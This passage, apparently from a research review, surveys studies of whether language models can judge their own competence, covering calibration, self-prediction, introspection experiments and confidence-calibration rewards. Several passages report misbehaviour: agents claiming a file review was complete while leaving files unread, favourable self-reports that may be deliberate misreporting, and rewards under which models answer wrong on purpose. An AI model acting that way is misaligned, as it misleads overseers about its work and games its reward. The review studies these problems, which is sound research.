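- To test for favouritism, researchers could show the same patch with different labels for who wrote it.
- To test whether appearance misleads the reviewer, they could compare tidy patches that fail with clumsy ones that work.
- If shared blind spots are the problem, an equally capable model from another family should be a better reviewer. Kaddour and colleagues' cross-family test was too small to tell.
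- If the reviewer mainly lacks evidence, letting it write and run its own tests should help most.

Extra information often helps models judge their own success. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering on question-answering tasks. The later estimates were modestly better in nearly all settings, with the largest gain in mathematics. The agents in *Last Step Matters* also judged their success most accurately after they had finished. By then, a search agent may have a web page in its context that confirms its answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had code they could not run. More information probably improves judgement when it lets the model check the answer, but may not when it only shows the answer.

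Agents can also misreport facts that are already in their context. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a set. In 68% of runs, the agent left some files unread. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its final message to have completed the review or did not mention the unread files. An accurate report required no forecasting, because the agent's transcript showed which files it had opened.

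### Do reasoning models do better?

On the SWE-bench tasks, models trained to reason at length did about as well as the other models or worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to be better calibrated and quicker to correct course. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is GPT-5.1, which the researchers ran with reasoning off and at a medium setting. With reasoning off, it told successes from failures significantly better after the task than at the first step, but at the medium setting it showed no significant improvement.

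Long reasoning also makes a model's stated confidence more useful relative to its token probabilities. A model that has reasoned its way to an answer tends to give that answer's tokens a high probability whether or not the answer is right, so that probability is a weaker sign of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons with reasoning models. Stated confidence is still not well calibrated, however.

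### Asking a different question

Some of models' errors in judging their own success may come from being asked about "confidence". In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate themselves from 1 to 10 after each answer on several scales, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. Across 38 kinds of task, ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. The best scale for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence on average.

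Picking the best of several scales after seeing the results exaggerates this gain. But adding effort to confidence also improved predictions for every model. So a model may have usable information about its success that a direct question about confidence doesn't elicit. This information need not come from access to its internal states, since a model can judge effort from the length of the answer in its context.

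*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 453 expert-level questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they could answer each one. A model scored a point if it said yes and had answered correctly, or said no and had answered wrongly. Models beat the benchmark's random baseline on most of its tests, but the baseline for this test is only 20.2%, whereas tossing a coin for each yes or no would score 50%. A model that got 15% of the questions right and always said no would score 85%. The score is therefore a poor measure of self-assessment unless the model's accuracy is reported beside it.

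The weakest of three groups of people beat the benchmark's median model by 50.6% on "self-awareness", the category that includes this test. However, each person answered only 15 questions from this test. The rest of the human score came from a test of recognising one's own writing, for which the researchers gave everyone full marks after a pilot with three people. The benchmark appeared in 2026, but its newest models are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025.

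### What has been checked on newer models

The two main studies, by Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al., also tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Later work has confirmed that GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra are overconfident, that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra can tell its successes from its failures better than chance, and that Kimi K2.6's estimates midway through a task are weak. Nobody seems to have repeated the other tests on newer models, including those that found the Claude family's improving trend, the Sonnet models' rising confidence and the benefit of looking for bugs, and the one that compared estimates before and after a task. None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

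*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model settled 9 of the other 87, with computer-checked proofs.

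| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average forecast was 62%, but its success rate was 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes this could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The successes were also not all independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

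Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems with the highest estimates will mostly be ones it has overrated. A mathematician who asked the model which problems to try would get the same kind of list. The ranking could still save that mathematician a lot of work, because the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, a fifth of the list, included four of the nine that the model settled.

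## When a model describes itself, is the answer about that model?

Suppose a model predicts that it will get a question about a minor eighteenth-century treaty wrong, and it does. The prediction may have rested only on the general fact that language models do badly on obscure history. Someone who had never used this model could have made the same prediction, so a good record of such predictions doesn't establish that the model has privileged access to its own competence.

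To test for privileged access, researchers compare a model's answers about itself with answers that can't draw on self-knowledge. They can have a different model make predictions about the first, or they can keep the same model and change the subject of the question.

### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did both. Their nine evaluations measure how accurately a model answers multiple-choice questions, how often it abandons a right answer when a user objects, whether it picks a wrong answer that earns more points, whether it shows demographic bias, and whether it lies under pressure. They also cover several things a model might do as an agent, such as breaking an airline's rules. The nine models tested gave twelve entries because three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each ran twice, once with reasoning off and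 once with it set to low. The other six were small or medium-sized.

Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the test of whether a model abandons right answers, the conditions are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned right answers in each subject, then asked it how often it would do so in 100 such situations. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, and a constant prediction scores 0.

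The control is the same question with "capable AI agents in general" in place of "you". If a model has self-knowledge to draw on, its answers should match its behaviour better when the question is about itself. The table shows average correlations between the answers and the tested model's behaviour.

| What the model saw | Its answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' average answer about themselves |
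|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped the model, but being asked about itself did not. The 95% confidence interval on the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 runs from a disadvantage of 0.10 for the question about "you" to an advantage of 0.03.

The 0.35 is partly a result of averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time, and these correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's.

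The result was similar when models were given records of past behaviour. When a model saw its own measured rates on other conditions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. Sonnet 4 may be better at reading records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

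The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor of a model's behaviour, at 0.53. Predictions from the exact questions added a little, with a correlation of 0.12 after the researchers controlled for that average. Blandfort and Pawar warn that even this remainder could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

### What the word "you" changes

Asking models about "you" did consistently produce more favorable estimates than asking about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 and 2 points higher, respectively.

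Models also seem to answer "would you" with a statement of policy and the general question with an estimate of frequency. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question was changed. The researchers also tried a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which the model gives only the number of items on a list that apply to it, but this recovered no useful signal. Their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

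Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question because it has less of this bias, but the individual estimates it produced were no more accurate. With the exact questions shown, the average error was 24 points for the general question and 23 for the one about "you".

In the same comparison, models shown the exact multiple-choice questions overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points on average. Their estimates for AI agents in general were also 5 points above the models' actual accuracy, so most of this overconfidence was about AI agents in general rather than about themselves specifically.

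Frontier models' self-reports from a description were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a real improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give more accurate self-reports, but the trend was not statistically significant.

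### How much was there to know about competence?

These results say much less about competence than about conduct. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour on each evaluation was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. For how often agents broke an airline's rules, the share was about 97%. For accuracy on multiple-choice questions it was only about 4%, because the models mostly did badly on the same subjects. Perfect self-knowledge would therefore hardly have improved on predictions based only on which subjects are hard for AI systems in general.

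The 4% also leaves out two things a user might want to know. One is a model's overall level, which doesn't affect correlation, so a model that scored 20 points below the others in every subject would have a model-specific share of zero. Suvarna and colleagues' results suggest that models don't judge their level well either. The other is which individual facts a model knows. Subject averages don't show this, because two models can each get 80% of astronomy questions right and miss different ones.

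Predicting accuracy also takes more than self-knowledge. A model that could predict its own answer exactly would still have to determine whether that answer was right.

Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact multiple-choice questions and asked how another, named model would do. In preliminary data, the predictions fit the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21), a hint that they reflect something specific to the predicting model. A model probably starts working on a question when it reads it, and how that goes affects its prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. The information is private in a sense, but the model doesn't use it as information about itself. A related advantage for self-prediction shrank from 0.17 to 0.03 on the final test data.

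In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer each multiple-choice question correctly, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate as either model. The comparison therefore reveals little about self-knowledge.

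Another of their results is better evidence that competence is largely shared across models. They trained a small model on the results of eight models. It predicted each model's successes better than a separate copy trained only on that model's results, by 0.041 AUROC on average, so the other models' results evidently helped.

### Predicting one's own next word

The best-known positive evidence comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about simple properties of answers the models had not yet given. For example, a model might have to name the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

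Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of prompt.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% right | 31.8% right (GPT-4o) |
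| GPT-4o | 49.4% right | 36.6% right (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Because the advantage appears in both directions, it can't come from one model being generally more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

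Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out what it would say and later layers extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since one pass through the layers can't compose a whole review. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also didn't extend to every short task. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user's challenge, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

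Self-simulation could help a model judge its competence, but only indirectly. It can produce the answer the model would give, such as "Fuji", but it can't show whether that answer is correct. If the model can also detect how its probability is spread over possible answers, it can estimate how consistent its answers would be, which is only a rough guide to accuracy.

### Does simulation count as introspection?

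In reply to this line of work, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that self-simulation involves privileged access, but argues that introspection in a stronger sense also requires the model to represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". The paper compares this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number crosses a threshold. The program's reports could be reliable even though nothing in it monitors the state as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the Binder result similarly. On this reading, a model predicts itself well because it can use its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of its own processing.

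Singh and colleagues also found that some apparent introspection needs no privileged access. In an earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well.

Other researchers have injected a concept such as "bread" into a model's activations and asked the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models sometimes do, with no false alarms in the standard set-up. It also reports that the ability appears after training on human preferences, not after pretraining. Singh and colleagues tested four models and found that they often reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may be detecting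 that something is unusual rather than that someone has altered their activations. Neither study tested whether a model can notice that it is about to fail.

### Explanations and counterfactuals

More recent models show a small advantage without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides. For example, a rise from 80% to 86% is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

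The researchers then replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. Across five families, a model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. GPT-5 models, for instance, scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. The advantage is small, since another model's explanation still provided 88–95% of the benefit.

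*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine types of question about a model's own behaviour, including how likely it is to answer correctly and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. Both said that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but when it was added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

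The benchmark compares each model with a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. If a prompt change alters a model's answer only 5% of the time, always replying "no change" is right 95% of the time, so 95% accuracy shows no skill. Current models beat this kind of rule but were far from perfect. Reinforcement fine-tuning on questions about their own behaviour raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on test questions from datasets they had not trained on.

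After training on how often a prompt change would alter an answer, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so the improvement did not depend on the models having private information. However, Qwen and GPT-OSS did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on the same task.

### Which findings conflict?

The evidence on privileged access, which van Duijn and colleagues call mixed, includes many results that concern different things. Binder and colleagues found an advantage only after fine-tuning, so negative results from models without that fine-tuning don't contradict theirs. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that models' judgements about sentences matched their own token probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025)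 tested whether models could tell if a text had been sampled at high or low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on another model's.

Blandfort and Pawar's negative result is also compatible with Binder and colleagues' positive one. A single pass through the layers can contain the next word, but it doesn't contain how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. A model could therefore predict its next word well and know little about its habits. (Fine-tuning on such rates improved self-prediction only narrowly and changed the behaviour itself.)

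Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge makes a model's explanations more informative, while Blandfort and Pawar conclude that self-descriptions are mostly generic. Their data conflict less than their conclusions. The explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study are about nine-tenths replaceable, so they are mostly generic too, and Blandfort and Pawar's intervals do not rule out a small advantage from self-knowledge.

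The self-modelling benchmark conflicts more directly with Binder and colleagues' results, because both studies trained models on their own behaviour and compared them with outsiders. Model size may explain some of the difference. Binder and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while the benchmark used one with 8 billion, and Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 points for the weaker GPT-3.5. The benchmark's questions are also harder to answer by simulation, because predicting whether a misleading statement will change an answer requires a model to anticipate its response to two prompts, often after several lines of working.

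Xiao and colleagues' conclusion about competence conflicts with Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's activations contain some private information about whether it will recall a fact correctly. The advantage from this information grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, as expected if it came from the model retrieving the fact from its own memory. It appeared only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, whereas Xiao and colleagues' comparison included all questions. Repeating their comparison on only the questions where Llama and Qwen differ, scored by AUROC, would show whether a model can also report the information its activations contain.

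## Can training make a model report its competence correctly?

Models may report their competence badly because their training seldom rewards accurate reports. Developers can change this by scoring a model's stated confidence along with its answer. This method works well on questions like the ones in training and less well on others. A 2026 experiment on ten models suggests one reason is that, on unfamiliar questions, a trained model's stated confidence reflects how consistent its answers are, whether or not they are right.

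### What a right-or-wrong score rewards

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and must state its confidence after the answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6 whether the model states 5%, 60% or 100%. Because the stated confidence comes after the answer and doesn't affect the reward, the policy-gradient updates on the confidence tokens average out to zero. This reward therefore doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence honestly or to exaggerate it. Any change in stated confidence during training is a side effect of training on the answers, or chance.

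The same reward does affect whether a model admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes up this point. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right averages 0.1 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

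Kalai and colleagues propose a different way of scoring. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance it would average +0.6, and at exactly 75% it would break even.

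### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

Researchers usually cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the claim that training after pretraining harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback made calibration worse even when accuracy improved.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked this on six newer open models, comparing the pretrained version of each with the version tuned to follow instructions. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the probabilities of the answer tokens as the model's confidence. Tuning raised accuracy by about 4 points on average, but average calibration error rose from 6 points to 22 in ordinary chat use. The chat format accounted for only about 3 of those 16 added points. The increase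 ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 for the smaller Gemma model.

When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the pretrained models were already badly calibrated, with an average error of 39 points, and the tuned models had an average error of 61 points. This test is harsher because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so the stated percentages didn't have to add up to 100% as token probabilities do. Still, the result is what we would expect if pretraining directly calibrates only token probabilities.

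A model can become less well calibrated without becoming worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, again using token probabilities. The AUROC on trivia questions was 0.847 before tuning and 0.833 after. The model's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct before tuning and 26% after, but on a second set of questions the tuned version did slightly better, at 16% against 14.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may harm self-assessment especially in science, citing M-ratios that Cacioli has since dropped. On the measure that replaced them, science and technology still shows the largest loss, from 26% to 14%, while sports shows a gain, from 27% to 35%. Cacioli tested only one pair of models, so it is hard to know whether these results hold more widely.

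Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated its effect by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first copy learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a right-or-wrong reward. The second learned through supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions. The third learned through on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model gave feedback on every token of the copy's own attempts. The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the token probabilities were.

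| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident tenth voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it would fail. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.68, so the confidence still carried information about which problems the model would solve. The first token of a solution is often part of a stock opening, and its probability may depend more on phrasing than on the problem. Once the solutions were complete, however, the reinforced model's confidence was more useful than that of the other two trained copies. Counting only its most confident solutions in the vote raised accuracy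 by 5 points, whereas the same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two.

Other experiments found little effect from reinforcement. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured confidence by how far a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning. Reinforcement with a right-or-wrong reward moved the average calibration error from 17 to 19 points for a Llama model and from 20 to 21 for a Mistral model, and left it at 26 for a Qwen model. In theory, such a reward pushes a model towards always giving the same answer, which should harm calibration more than it did here. Perhaps training on 10,000 questions was too little for the effect to show.

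Rewarding a model for flattery did not clearly worsen its calibration in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026). Sahoo used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident wording. Calibration error on ordinary multiple-choice questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38), so the title overstates the result. The model often resisted the planted answers before training, and 750 training steps may not have changed it much. The test also included no user with a mistaken belief to agree with, and flattery would probably distort confidence most when there is one.

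### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes after its answer. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards work out as follows:

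| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under RLCR, a model that states q when its true chance of success is p earns an average reward of p² − (q − p)². The second term penalizes misstating the chance and is zero when q equals p, so an honest model earns p². Because p² grows with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without that incentive, it could become perfectly calibrated by writing nonsense and stating 0%. Under RLCR that earns nothing, while an attempt with a 10% chance of success, reported as 10%, earns 0.01 on average.

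The RLCR reward is exactly the average score on the quiz with a threshold if the threshold is drawn at random in a particular way. The model first states its confidence, and software then draws a threshold t with probability density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds likelier than high ones. If the stated confidence is above the threshold, the answer is scored under the quiz's rules. Otherwise, the model is treated as having abstained. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that encourages both honest confidence and best effort can be built from such random thresholds, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

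### When deliberate mistakes pay

Replacing the squared term with the log loss used in pretraining could reward deliberate mistakes, even though log loss is one of many scores that are best when the stated probability is the true one. For a stated probability q, the reward would be 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model with a 30% chance of success would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, but it would get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. Tan and colleagues calculate that deliberate mistakes get a higher reward whenever the true chance of success is below about 65%.

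When a model states low confidence in an answer that turns out to be right, it gets the reward for a right answer minus a penalty for the low confidence. If the penalty is larger than the reward, the model would have scored higher with a wrong answer. The squared penalty is never more than 1, which is the reward for a right answer. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can exceed any fixed reward.

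Limiting the penalty works only if the limit is low enough. Doubling the squared term allows a penalty of up to 2 against a reward of 1, so a model scores higher by answering wrong on purpose whenever its true chance of being correct is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues saw the predicted collapse in an artificial guessing game, where a model trained with the logarithmic score always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Their model did not collapse on real questions. Tan and colleagues did see the collapse on real questions, with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed at random.

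| Reward | Right on easy questions | Right on medium | Right on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| RLCR with the squared term doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |

As the theory predicts, the doubled penalty did relatively more damage on harder questions, where the chance of success is more often below the break-even point. The failing models sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might well prefer that to a confident mistake, but these models also failed to answer many questions they could have answered. Results varied widely on other problem sets, with both faulty rewards reducing accuracy to zero on one mathematics set and doing little harm on another.

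The choice of reward can also make a model overconfident or underconfident. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overstatement more than understatement, and others that do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned towards the error that was penalised less. Models trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward were the most overconfident.

### How much the reward helps

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They trained one comparison model with only the right-or-wrong reward. In a second comparison, they kept that model's answers but took the confidence from a separate model of the same size, trained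 to judge those answers.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, calibration error | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

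The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, although the paper describes such rewards as harmful to calibration. The error fell only because the model gave more right answers. The model stated nearly 100% confidence every time, and a model that always states 100% and is right 63% of the time has an error of 0.37. On the other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

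RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. A model could also achieve a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy, 62%, every time. But the RLCR model used the whole range of confidence levels, and its Brier score was somewhat better, at 0.21 compared with 0.236 for a constant 62%. So it learned the right overall level of confidence very well and was moderately good at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

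On the other question sets, the error of 0.21 was about half that of the alternatives without calibration training, but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Averages can also be misleading. On a set of common-sense questions, the model with the right-or-wrong reward looked well calibrated because it always stated 85–100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

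The token probabilities of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward still contained information that its stated confidence didn't. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. So on this dataset, RLCR made stated confidence about as informative as token probabilities that a developer could already read from the other model. On the other datasets, RLCR had a clear lead, 0.68 against 0.60.

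The good results also don't show privileged access, because a separate judge can do as well or better. With training on mathematics instead, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate judge also reached 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

RLCR models write a short analysis of what might be wrong before stating their confidence, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for the same analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an error of 0.09.

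Rewarding abstention helped less. The model got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so it learned only whether its chance of being right was above 50%. When the researchers told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. They add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and so stop improving at them.

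How well RLCR works seems to depend on the model and the task. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, it lowered the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23. Yu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, got errors of 0.18 to 0.24 with RLCR on three models that answered only 21–30% of HotpotQA questions correctly. They also found that an RLCR model could state quite different confidences for answers with the same meaning.

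*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The trained models' confidence rose more on questions they went on to answer correctly than on those they got wrong, which suggests that they used their reasoning to make the second estimate instead of repeating the first.

### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

Training can also improve a model's feeling of knowing before it answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained three Qwen models on yes-or-no answers about whether they knew something, after which their confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75. A score like this doesn't show what the confidence is based on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined that question in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026).

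The study used ten open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered directly without reasoning. It defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. It then trained a copy of each model to predict that number from the question alone. Training kept the copy's original weights frozen and adjusted only a small addition to them and a linear probe on the last layer. The test questions came from topics outside the training set, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

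The models' confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy before training and 0.73 after, but the two figures were measured differently. The first uses percentages the models stated in words, and the second uses the output of the trained probe. The researchers point out that an untrained probe couldn't serve as a baseline because it gives arbitrary numbers. A probe trained on the unmodified models could have served as one, and it would have shown how much of the 0.73 correlation came from information already in the activations. The trained copies also lost the ability to answer questions, so each is closer to a critic, a separate network that predicts another's success, than to a model that answers and reports how sure it is.

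The main finding concerns questions on which a model's accuracy and output consistency differ widely. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 1%, but its output consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 (equal probabilities) to 1 (certainty), so a prediction of accuracy based on consistency would be badly wrong.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right and also on many that it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the chance level, although the model's accuracy was far lower than that on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

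Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The arithmetic topics in the test lay between those in training, while philosophy was far from all of them. To check this, they tested every trained copy on every set of questions. Predictions from copies trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Predictions from copies trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic, so arithmetic isn't simply a subject in which accuracy is easy to predict. Across about 38,000 individual questions, predictions leaned further towards consistency the less a question resembled those in training.

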